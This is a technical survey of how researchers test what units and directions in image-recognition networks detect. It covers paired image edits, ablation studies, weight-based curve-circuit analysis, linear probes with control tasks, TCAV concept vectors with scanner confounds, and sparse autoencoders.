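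The editor failed to remove the object in two of the examples shown for unit 168 and in one for unit 1099. Most of the edits for unit 489 worked, but the editor also altered unrelated features, and the activation rose in one of the six examples. Some edited images had a different resolution from the originals. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that this artificially lowered activations when they edited larger numbers of images. They therefore recommend inspecting the edits by hand.

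They report no placebo edit, and almost any change to a strongly activating photograph is likely to lower the activation. A fall to nearly zero is harder to explain this way, so the results are good evidence that something in the edited regions was necessary. They don't show that the volcano as such was necessary, since the editor may have removed a cone-shaped mountain and a plume of smoke together. Erasing only the smoke, or a different mountain of similar size, would help narrow down what the unit responds to. The results also come from selected units with a strong link to their labels, so they can't show how often the labels are right.

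### Tests with known answers

The paired estimate has an older counterpart for whole classifiers. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept C as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the classifier's score for image I, and E is the average over images. The "do" means that someone adds or removes the concept and leaves everything else alone, rather than selecting images that happen to have it. For example, cars and bicycles often appear together in street scenes. A classifier's bicycle score may therefore be higher on images with cars, even if erasing the cars would leave the score unchanged. To apply the definition to a hidden unit, an experimenter can replace f(I) with the unit's activation.

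Goyal and colleagues checked this on drawings of a single bar, which a classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. Changing a bar's colour had no effect on the classifier's score. But the average scores for red and green bars differed by 0.21, because red bars were more often horizontal.

For more realistic images, they used a dataset of objects pasted onto photographs of scenes. Yang and Kim (2019) had built it in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* to evaluate methods that highlight the pixels behind a classifier's answer. The dataset combines ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, and each object is placed at random. Every combination has 1,000 images, so the object doesn't help predict the scene. When Yang and Kim left out the objects, the accuracy of a classifier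 trained to name them fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the accuracy of one trained to name the scenes rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

Yang and Kim then varied how informative an object was. They pasted a dog into every image of a bamboo forest and into every image of zero to nine other kinds of scene. When only bamboo forests had dogs, leaving out the dog reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The loss shrank abruptly, from between 14 and 21 percentage points with dogs in up to six kinds of scene to at most 2 points with dogs in seven or more. If the dogs were the only pasted objects in these images, the classifier may have relied partly on their seams. Pasting in a backpack as a placebo would have tested this.

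Goyal and colleagues used the same kind of image to compare ways of estimating a causal effect. They trained classifiers to distinguish bathrooms from showers and varied how often each kind of scene contained a pasted object. They also trained a generator that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it with or without the object. They used it either to generate both versions from one code or to compare the original image with a generated version. The table shows the effect on the bathroom score:

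| Images with the object (bathroom / shower) | True effect | Two generated versions | Original and generated version | Difference without any editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |

Comparing two generated versions gave an estimate close to the true effect, while comparing an original with a generated version gave only about half of the true effect in the middle two rows. One likely reason is that two generated versions share the generator's flaws, which largely cancel out. Rebuilding the original without changing the object would provide a placebo for the original-versus-generated comparison.

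The researchers also proposed two checks on an editing method, and ran them on pictures of coloured digits. Changing the digit should have a large effect, and the average was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Changing a meaningless feature they had added at random should have almost no effect, and the effect was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though passing both doesn't prove that it is right.

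Researchers still paste objects into images, for example in *From Pixels to Perception* (2025), because they then know exactly which pixels belong to the object. Others now build the whole image from known parts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses eight pairs of simple features to compare the importance its method assigns to a concept with the measured effect of changing that concept. For empty or filled shapes, the expected names were not significantly important, and "loops" and "spots" fitted better. For striped and solid shapes, "bars" and "cube" fitted better. An experimenter can therefore know what changed in an image without knowing which word best describes the network's response.

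*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) describes a benchmark with 16 abstract patterns and three classes. Two logical rules define each class, and each rule refers to eight of the patterns. The images show the patterns at random positions and sizes on a tiled background, so a network should not be able to identify a pattern by its position or size. The benchmark tests a method of explaining classifiers, but an experimenter could also use it to test whether a unit detects a pattern, by redrawing an image without that pattern. Redrawing the image leaves no seam where the pattern was. However, the new image may not satisfy any of the rules, which would make it unlike every image in the dataset. A unit that detects a pattern on tiles may also behave differently on a photograph.

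### A checklist for paired edits

1. Choose photographs from the unit's whole activation range, and decide on the edits before seeing any results. Use weakly activating photographs for insertion, so that the activation has room to rise.
2. Make the test and placebo edits with the same tool, at the same size and resolution. Include a near miss among the placebos.
3. Ask people who can't see the activations, or a separate detection model, whether each edit worked and whether anything else changed. Exclude failed edits before looking at the activations, and report how many there were. If one removal in five fails completely, a true fall of 2.0 will look like 1.6.
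4. Repeat the edits on varied backgrounds, including some where the concept rarely appears. Report the net effect for each type of background, since an effect limited to kitchens is evidence only about kitchens.
5. Vary the dose by changing the size, contrast or number of copies of the concept, with a matching placebo each time. If the test and placebo effects grow equally fast, the unit is probably responding to the editing.
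6. Report rises as well as falls, and show the results for individual photographs. An average of zero could mean that the edit had no effect, or that it excited the unit in some scenes and suppressed it in others.

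## Switching the unit off and reading its connections

An experimenter can test whether the network's answers depend on a unit by disabling the unit and leaving the picture unchanged. This is called unit ablation, and it differs from image removal, which erases the concept from the picture without changing the network. The experimenter can also read the weights that connect the unit to the layers before and after it. These weights show how the network computes the unit's activation and where that activation goes next.

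### How to ablate a unit

To ablate a supposed bed detector in a network that recognises scenes, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. List the classes that should need the concept, such as bedrooms, and some that shouldn't, such as waterfalls.
2. Run labelled test images through the intact network and record its accuracy on each class.
3. Run the same images again, replacing the unit's activation at every position with a substitute value. Leave the weights alone and don't retrain the network.
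4. Calculate how far accuracy fell on each class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other units from the same layer for comparison.

If the network uses the unit to recognise beds, switching the unit off should reduce accuracy much more on bedrooms than on waterfalls. Class scores are worth recording too, because a score can fall a long way before the predicted class changes.

The result of switching a unit off depends on the value that replaces its activation. If a unit with activation a feeds a later unit through a weight w, replacing a with r changes the later unit's summed input by w(r − a). Experimenters usually set r to zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation on another image.

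Switching a unit off by setting it to zero can put the network in a state that no image would normally produce. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, and is multiplied by a weight w of 2 before being added to a later sum. The unit then changes the sum by at most 4 from one image to another, but setting it to zero lowers the sum by between 8 and 12 on every image. Training adjusted the later weights to a steady contribution of about 10, so removing it may reduce accuracy even if the unit carried little information about the image.

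Setting a unit to its average activation avoids this problem but creates another for units that seldom fire. A unit with an activation of 20 on one image in ten, and zero on the rest, has an average of 2, a value it never takes. Setting it to 2 changes its activation on every image, while setting it to zero changes only the images on which it fires. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared the two methods in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average, probably because many of the units were silent most of the time, which would make zero their most common value.

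The result also depends on whether the experimenter takes the average before or after the network replaces negative values with zero. For the curve unit 3b:379, the average before this step is about −200, and substituting it there silences the unit. Substituting the average taken after this step makes the unit fire weakly everywhere.

An activation copied from another image is at least a value that the unit really produces. If the other image has no bed, the copy removes the bed signal. But the combination of activations can still be unnatural, because the units for pillows and blankets stay active while the bed unit is inactive. The copy also brings in the unit's response to everything else in the other image, so it is better to repeat the test with many images and average the results.

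### Redundancy

Ablating a unit may not change a network's answer even if the unit contributes to it. Suppose two units each have an activation of 10 when a dog is present, and a later unit fires if their sum exceeds 5. Ablating either one leaves a sum of 10, so the later unit still fires. An experimenter would have to ablate both to see that the network uses them.

Some training methods encourage this kind of duplication. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so the network has to work without them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could do this by copying the information in one unit to several others, but it would need only enough copies to withstand the share switched off in training. They trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost very little accuracy until the share of ablated units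 passed the share used in training. Beyond that, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on the correct ones.

A small effect from ablating one unit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use that unit. Ablating groups of units helps, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs.

### Use and detection

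Ablating a unit tests whether the network uses it, not what it detects. Suppose a researcher calls a unit a skier detector, but it responds to snow. Nearly every photograph of a ski resort contains snow, so ablating the unit will probably make the network worse at recognizing ski resorts, as the researcher would expect if the unit detected skiers. A larger fall in accuracy would show that the unit is more important, but would not make the name more likely to be right.

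The choice of classes can help a little in telling whether the unit responds to snow or to skiers. If it responds to snow, ablating it should also lower the network's accuracy on classes such as glaciers, which rarely contain skiers. But glaciers and ski resorts share other features, including mountains and bright, pale areas. To tell these apart from snow, an experimenter has to go back to measuring the unit's activations, using edited or drawn images.

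The opposite mistake is to conclude that a unit doesn't detect the named feature because ablating it has no effect. Removing even a perfect curve detector would have little effect if the other nine curve units supplied nearly the same information.

### Are selective units important?

In 2018, two groups published ablation results that seemed to conflict. Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks perform well on new data while others only memorise their training data. They studied a network with two hidden layers for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated its class selectivity, which compares its average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on the other classes. Then they set the unit's activation to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test images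 increased.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.095 for the digit network. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on each class separately. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half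 the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

These results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over classes. If every class has the same number of test images, then

fall in overall accuracy = sum of the falls in class accuracy / number of classes

The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, which lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.1 points. Even a unit whose removal made one class impossible to recognise, without affecting the others, would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Selectivity also needn't predict overall importance, because removing a unit that lowers accuracy by 30 points on one class has the same effect on the average as removing one that lowers it by one point on each of 30 classes. The loss that Morcos and colleagues measured is an average over images,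 so it hides concentrated damage in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed in one network that switching off units with higher class selectivity tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's worst-affected class from how well the unit matched each of about 1,200 labelled concepts. In networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was correct for 39% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

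Picking the class with the largest fall in accuracy out of 365 exaggerates small effects. Each scene class had 200 test images. If ablation changed whether the network was right on 10 of them, with gains and losses equally likely, the standard deviation of the change in accuracy would be √10/200, or 1.6 points. The largest fall among 365 classes would then typically be nearly 5 points by chance. Falls of 23 and 50 points are far too large to explain this way.

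Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, which benefit equally from picking the worst class, and found less concentrated damage than with single channels. To remove a direction d of length 1 from a list of activations x, one calculates

x − (x·d)d

where x·d is the direction's activation. For example, removing a direction with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 changes activations of 5 and 10 to −1.6 and 1.2. A channel that never gives negative values now has one, so this kind of ablation is more unnatural than setting a channel to zero. Random directions still did less damage, which makes the result for channels more convincing.

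### Later results

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ablated groups of units in VGG-16, an older convolutional network that they studied in a version trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each one's removal damaged a class on the training images, then measured the effects of removing groups on new images. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the results:

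| Units set to zero | Ski resort against all other scenes (guessing = 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing = 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns use different scales. The first averages the hit rate and the share of other scenes the network correctly rejects. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the hit rate for ski resorts was about 63% at first, 28% without the four units and 7% without the 20. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the damage wasn't just a general effect of switching off 20 units. The pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average.

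Bau and colleagues conclude that the units' object detection is not spurious. The experiment is strong evidence that the network uses the units, but their names come from a separate test. Unit 150 was labelled an aeroplane detector because its active regions overlapped with aeroplanes, with an IoU of 9%. On ImageNet, a threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. If the unit fired on 85.6% of aeroplane images and did not fire on 85.6% of other images, and aeroplanes made up two of 1,000 equally common classes, only about 1% of its firings would be correct. The unit could therefore be very useful for recognising airfields and still be a poor aeroplane detector on its own.

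An experiment with adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a network, separates use from detection more directly. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort, with no change visible to a person, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became more active where there were no such objects. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had shown to be important to the original or the new class. The network was still using its bed units on these images even though they weren't detecting beds.

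Averaging over classes explains much of the conflict with Morcos and colleagues, but not all of it. Their digit network had only ten classes, so a loss of 30 points on one digit would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 3 points. Yet many highly selective units in that network had very little effect when switched off. Those units were probably unnecessary even for recognising the digit they responded to most, perhaps because other units carried the same information.

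A unit's importance also depends partly on how the network was trained. Both groups found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, makes individual units less specific to one class. Zhou and colleagues also found that applying dropout to a layer greatly reduced the damage that ablating its units did to the worst-affected class, and left fewer units that matched a concept. However, ablating units in the preceding layer did more damage.

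Two studies are consistent with these findings. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, compared units with others in the same layer without using class labels. They again found that interpretable units were not critical to performance on new data.

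Selectivity for a class also differs from selectivity for a visual feature. Curves occur in nearly every class, so a perfect curve detector would have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues say that they didn't measure selectivity for features and that their results may not apply to it. Bau and colleagues later found that the units that best matched a visual concept were among the most important units for many classes. In Oikarinen and Weng's 2024 ablations of ResNet-50, most of a channel's effect came from images outside its top 10%. Switching off a unit may therefore reduce accuracy on a class by removing weak responses that the unit's name doesn't cover.

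### How the network builds a curve detector

Olah's group used the weights in three of their seven arguments about curve detectors. The argument from feature implementation is based on the weights leading into a unit. A curve unit in layer 3b of InceptionV1 receives input from smaller, earlier curve units and from line units in 3a. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects it to each channel in 3a, with one weight for each relative position.

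Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights to a 3b unit from an early curve unit with the same orientation form the shape of a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The 3b unit's activation therefore rises when small pieces of curve lie along that arc. The weights from early units that respond to the opposite orientation are negative all along the arc. When the early unit's orientation is slightly different, the weights are often stronger at the end of the arc that fits it better.

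For example, suppose five positions along the arc each have a weight of 1, and a matching early unit has an activation of 10 at each position. Together, these positions add 50 to the sum. A straight edge that touches the arc at only one of them adds 10, and a curve facing the other way lowers the sum. The weights thus predict the strong, weak and negative responses that the group observed with photographs and drawings.

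*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that curve units in layer 3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in 3b don't. Negative weights from units with the opposite orientation may explain this difference, since they would suppress the weak response.

This kind of evidence doesn't depend on which images the experimenter tests. If a second kind of picture could make the unit fire strongly, its signal would have to arrive through the weights, and Olah and colleagues saw nothing there to suggest such a picture. However, they don't understand the role of many of the smaller weights. There are 256 channels in 3a, so 6,400 weights lead to each of these units. If 1,000 of them were only 0.02 each but were multiplied by activations of 10, they would add 200 to the sum, enough to raise 3b:379 from its average of −200 to the point where it starts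 to fire.

As with attribution, a wrong name for a unit in 3a would lead to a wrong account of 3b. For curves, the researchers could trace the connections back a few layers to the first, whose weights apply directly to pixels and can be viewed as small pictures. Tracing the connections back to pixels gives better evidence than relying on another unit's name.

The argument from feature use is based on which units receive the curve units' output. Layer 4a contains units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, and the curve units feed into them as expected. If they had fed mainly into fur detectors, there would have been reason to doubt that they detect curves. But these connections don't show how much the network's final answer depends on the curve units, which ablation can test.

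### The hand-written replacement

If researchers understand how a network detects curves, they should be able to build a curve detector without training one. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes how researchers did this with a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, leading up to the curve detectors. The program followed their account of the algorithm instead of copying the trained weights. Edge detectors feed into line detectors, lines and small curves feed into larger curves, and the same pattern of weights repeats at each orientation.

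In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then showed drawn curves to both sets of units and reported that the artificial units approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test of the explanation, because a vague or mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce a detector with similar responses.

The hand-written units show that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to produce the trained units' responses to drawn curves, but the trained units could do other things as well. The hand-written units work less well with varied colours and textures, so the trained weights must contain something they lack. Drawn curves are also the easiest case for an explanation based on lines and curves. A harder test would be to replace the original units in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and measure the change in its accuracy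 on photographs.

### High-level concepts

Olah and colleagues are optimistic about applying these arguments to more complex concepts. They write that drawing test images becomes laborious for a concept such as a dog's head, but the arguments based on connections remain easy to apply. Their main example spans four layers of InceptionV1. Separate pathways for heads facing left and right suppress each other, and units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. In support of this account, Olah reports that the network misclassified animals facing right when the group removed a unit for right-facing heads with necks.

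Finding a few of a unit's strong connections may well be easy, but explaining the unit completely is hard. The curve researchers expected to finish one family of ten units in a week, but it took them months. Curves were also a relatively easy case, because the units are close to the input and rotating one pattern of weights describes most of the family. A dog-head unit is harder because it depends on units for eyes, snouts and fur, and each of those needs its own explanation. In 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including a much larger share of those in the early layers.

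Polysemantic units add to the work and make ablation harder to interpret, because switching off 4e:55 removes its responses to both cats and cars. Using sparse autoencoders, Gorton (2024) found that at least some InceptionV1 channels that had previously seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. Even for curves, ablating only the clearly named channels could therefore leave part of the signal in place.

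## Probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoder features

A concept can have a direction of its own even when every channel that carries it is polysemantic. Suppose channel A has an activation of 10 for cats and for cars, while channel B has an activation of 10 for cars and zero for cats. Neither channel detects cats, but A − B is 10 for a cat and zero for a car. Researchers have several ways of finding such directions or of building a network around named concepts:

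| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A layer's activations on images labelled for the concept | A direction and its accuracy on new images | Whether the network uses the concept, or whether the direction follows a confound |
| Concept activation vector | Examples of the concept, random images and images of a class | The share of the class's images on which moving along the direction raises the class score | Which shared property of the examples the direction follows |
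| Sparse autoencoder | A layer's activations on unlabelled images | Thousands of directions without names | What each direction means, and whether the network uses it |
| Concept bottleneck | Images and a list of named concepts | A score for each concept, and a classifier that receives only those scores | Whether a concept's score depends on the concept in the image |

### Probes

To train a linear probe, an experimenter runs images with and without the concept through the network and records a layer's activations, x. The experimenter then fits weights w and a constant b so that

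w·x + b

is positive for images with the concept and negative for the others. The network itself doesn't change. The weights w define a direction, which the experimenter can then test like any other unit.

A probe's accuracy on its training images is almost meaningless. The probe has a weight for each activation in the layer, which is usually more weights than there are training images, so it can fit almost any labels. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet50, each using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

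A probe can also do well on new examples by memorising things that recur in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. Since these labels have no grammatical meaning, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They then calculated

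selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one, but it could memorise nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

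Control tasks need adapting for images. If every photograph gets its own random label, no probe can beat 50% on new photographs, however much it memorises. The labels have to depend on something that recurs across photographs, as words recur across sentences. For example, an experimenter could give each ImageNet category a random label, so that all tabby cats count as positive and all sports cars as negative.

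*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but would have only one label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. A layer that makes individual words easy to identify could therefore have low selectivity even if it encodes grammar well. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a baseline for probes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds random directions as another control for language models and measures each result against how much the controls vary. By that measure, a five-point lead over a control is much stronger evidence when repeated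 controls differ by one point than when they differ by five.

### When a probe reads the wrong thing

Random labels can't reveal that a probe relies on a confound, because a confound predicts the real label. To find out how much this matters, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built probes without using any examples of the concept. For example, they trained an ordinary probe for horses, collected images without horses that it classified as horses, and trained a new probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses. They then tested the new probe on real horses. Across all 148 objects, these new probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Their directions were also similar to those of the ordinary probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the similarity between the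 probes for sinks and toilets was 0.44.

The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the object. This is plausible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The original horse probe already separates its false positives from its negative training images, so the new probe could do well just by reproducing that boundary. It can pick up information about horses this way even though none of its training images contain one. Some of the false positives may also have been cows or zebras, which share much of a horse's shape. Having people choose photographs of empty stables and fields would be a cleaner test.

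A probe that detects the right concept doesn't show that the network uses it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a network that classifies skin lesions. The researchers trained it on images without an artificial microscope-lens mark, so it couldn't have learned to treat the mark as a sign of melanoma. They then examined it with test images in which the mark and melanoma occurred together more and more often. Although only the test images changed, a linear probe's estimate of the mark's importance rose to as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts tested.

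Their own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations into the shares explained by each concept, given the other concepts and the diagnosis, plus an unexplained share. It attributed less than 1% to the mark in the clean network's last two layers. The mark's relative importance rose to 43% in the final scores of the networks trained with it. ICON also found the mark in the clean network's early layers, where it was readable simply because it was in the picture, but later layers filtered it out.

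ICON still relies on correlations. It assigns variation that several concepts share to whichever concept contributes most, so it could assign it to the wrong one when two concepts nearly always occur together. To confirm that a network uses a concept, an experimenter has to remove the concept's direction from the activations, as in the ablation of random directions, and record the network's outputs.

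### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with a measure of how the class score responds to its direction. Their method, known as TCAV, works as follows:

1. Collect examples of a concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images. In one experiment, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept.
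3. For each image x of a class, such as zebras, calculate how fast the class score h would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly along v. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(x)·v, where ∇h(x) lists how fast the score changes with each activation.
4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.
5. Repeat with different random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

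For example, if ∇h(x) is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) is 1.2 − 0.8, or 0.4. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8.

The TCAV score counts only signs, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A vector that raises the zebra score slightly on every image gets 1, while a vector that raises it a lot on half the images and lowers it on the rest gets 0.5. In a layer that feeds directly into the class scores, such as the last averaged channels of InceptionV1, ∇h is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

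The comparison with 0.5 works because a random direction is as likely to raise the class score as to lower it. With 500 runs, however, even small differences from 0.5 become statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.009, so an average of 0.53 would pass the significance test. An experimenter can learn more by training another 500 vectors with random images in place of the concept examples, then comparing the two distributions of scores.

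Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written on them. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at maps of the pixels that mattered most, they correctly judged whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

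One test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Aneurysms typical of more severe disease had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded grade 1 cases as 2, and a doctor said she would want it to give the aneurysms less weight. But these aneurysms appear more often in grade 2 images, so the concept vector might have captured something else about those images.

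### How a concept vector becomes a scanner vector

The same problem arises when all the concept examples come from one scanner. Suppose a chest X-ray network has a layer whose activations rise by 1 along one direction when there is fluid around the lung, and by 3 along a perpendicular direction when the image comes from a portable scanner. The experimenter subtracts the average activations for the comparison images from the average for the concept examples, then scales the resulting vector to length 1. This is a common alternative to using a probe's weights.

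| Images with fluid | Images without fluid | Difference (fluid, scanner) | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All portable | All fixed | (1, 3) | (0.32, 0.95) |
| Half portable | Half portable | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The vector in the top row has the label "fluid" but mostly represents the scanner. Suppose the network's disease score rises by 2 for each unit of the scanner signal and doesn't depend on fluid, so ∇h is (0, 2). S(x) is then 1.9 on every image, the TCAV score is 1, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that fluid raises the disease score. With the balanced vector, S(x) is zero. Repeating the test 500 times with other images from the fixed scanner wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the scanner would differ between the two sets every time.

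*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled, and warns that the TCAV score for one concept then includes the effect of the other. Taking both sets from the same scanner, or in the same proportions from each scanner, avoids this. For a vector that represents the confound itself, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples from one class, so that the vector doesn't also pick up the real signs of that class. It also helps to look at which images match the vector best. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

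### A concept-vector study that fell short of its baseline

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, applied concept vectors to two large collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it. For each finding, they trained vectors on sets of 250 X-rays with the label and 250 without. They then moved an image's code along the vector, rebuilt the image and mapped what had changed. If the vector represents the finding, the changes should overlap with a box drawn around the finding.

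The table compares the overlap (IoU) with that of Latent Shift, an older method guided by a classifier:

| Finding | Latent Shift | Averaged NIH vectors | Averaged CheXpert vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 | 0.219 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.096 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 | not tested |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.0004 | not tested |

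Only the averaged NIH vectors for an enlarged heart beat the older method, and Maksudov and colleagues say their approach doesn't outperform the baseline in its current form. They suggest that the autoencoder rebuilds small details poorly, and that small findings appear in different parts of the lung while the heart stays in roughly the same place.

They also found that vectors for the same finding were similar across the two collections. For collapsed lung tissue, the averaged vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.41, compared with about zero for random vectors. Because the researchers used disease labels in place of concept examples, the vectors could be similar because of the finding itself or because of something else that accompanies its label in both collections.

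### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors can find only concepts that an experimenter has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labels. It converts a layer's activations x into a longer list z, then uses z to rebuild them:

z = max(0, W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)
x̂ = W₂z + b₁

Each column of W₂ is a direction, and the matching entry in z is its activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

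‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total activation, which encourages most entries of z to be zero. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many directions can be active.

This objective does not refer to concepts that people recognise, and it can even be lower when two of them are combined into one direction. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and their activations on an image are 3 and 4. Using both directions adds 7λ to the total. A single direction between them can represent the same combination with an activation of 5, adding only 5λ. If the concepts usually occur together in similar proportions, training may therefore produce one direction for the pair. This matters for the studies below because medical findings often occur together.

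In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. For layer 3b, Gorton used only the branch that contains most of the known curve units. Gorton then repeated Olah's group's test with drawn curves. Some of the autoencoders' directions closely matched the known units, and others filled several of the gaps between the orientations those units cover.

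The autoencoder also split a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It produced mainly one direction for each orientation, plus a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault in the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell, while those of the two single-curve directions rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but also means that what counts as a feature depends partly on the experimenter's choice of λ.

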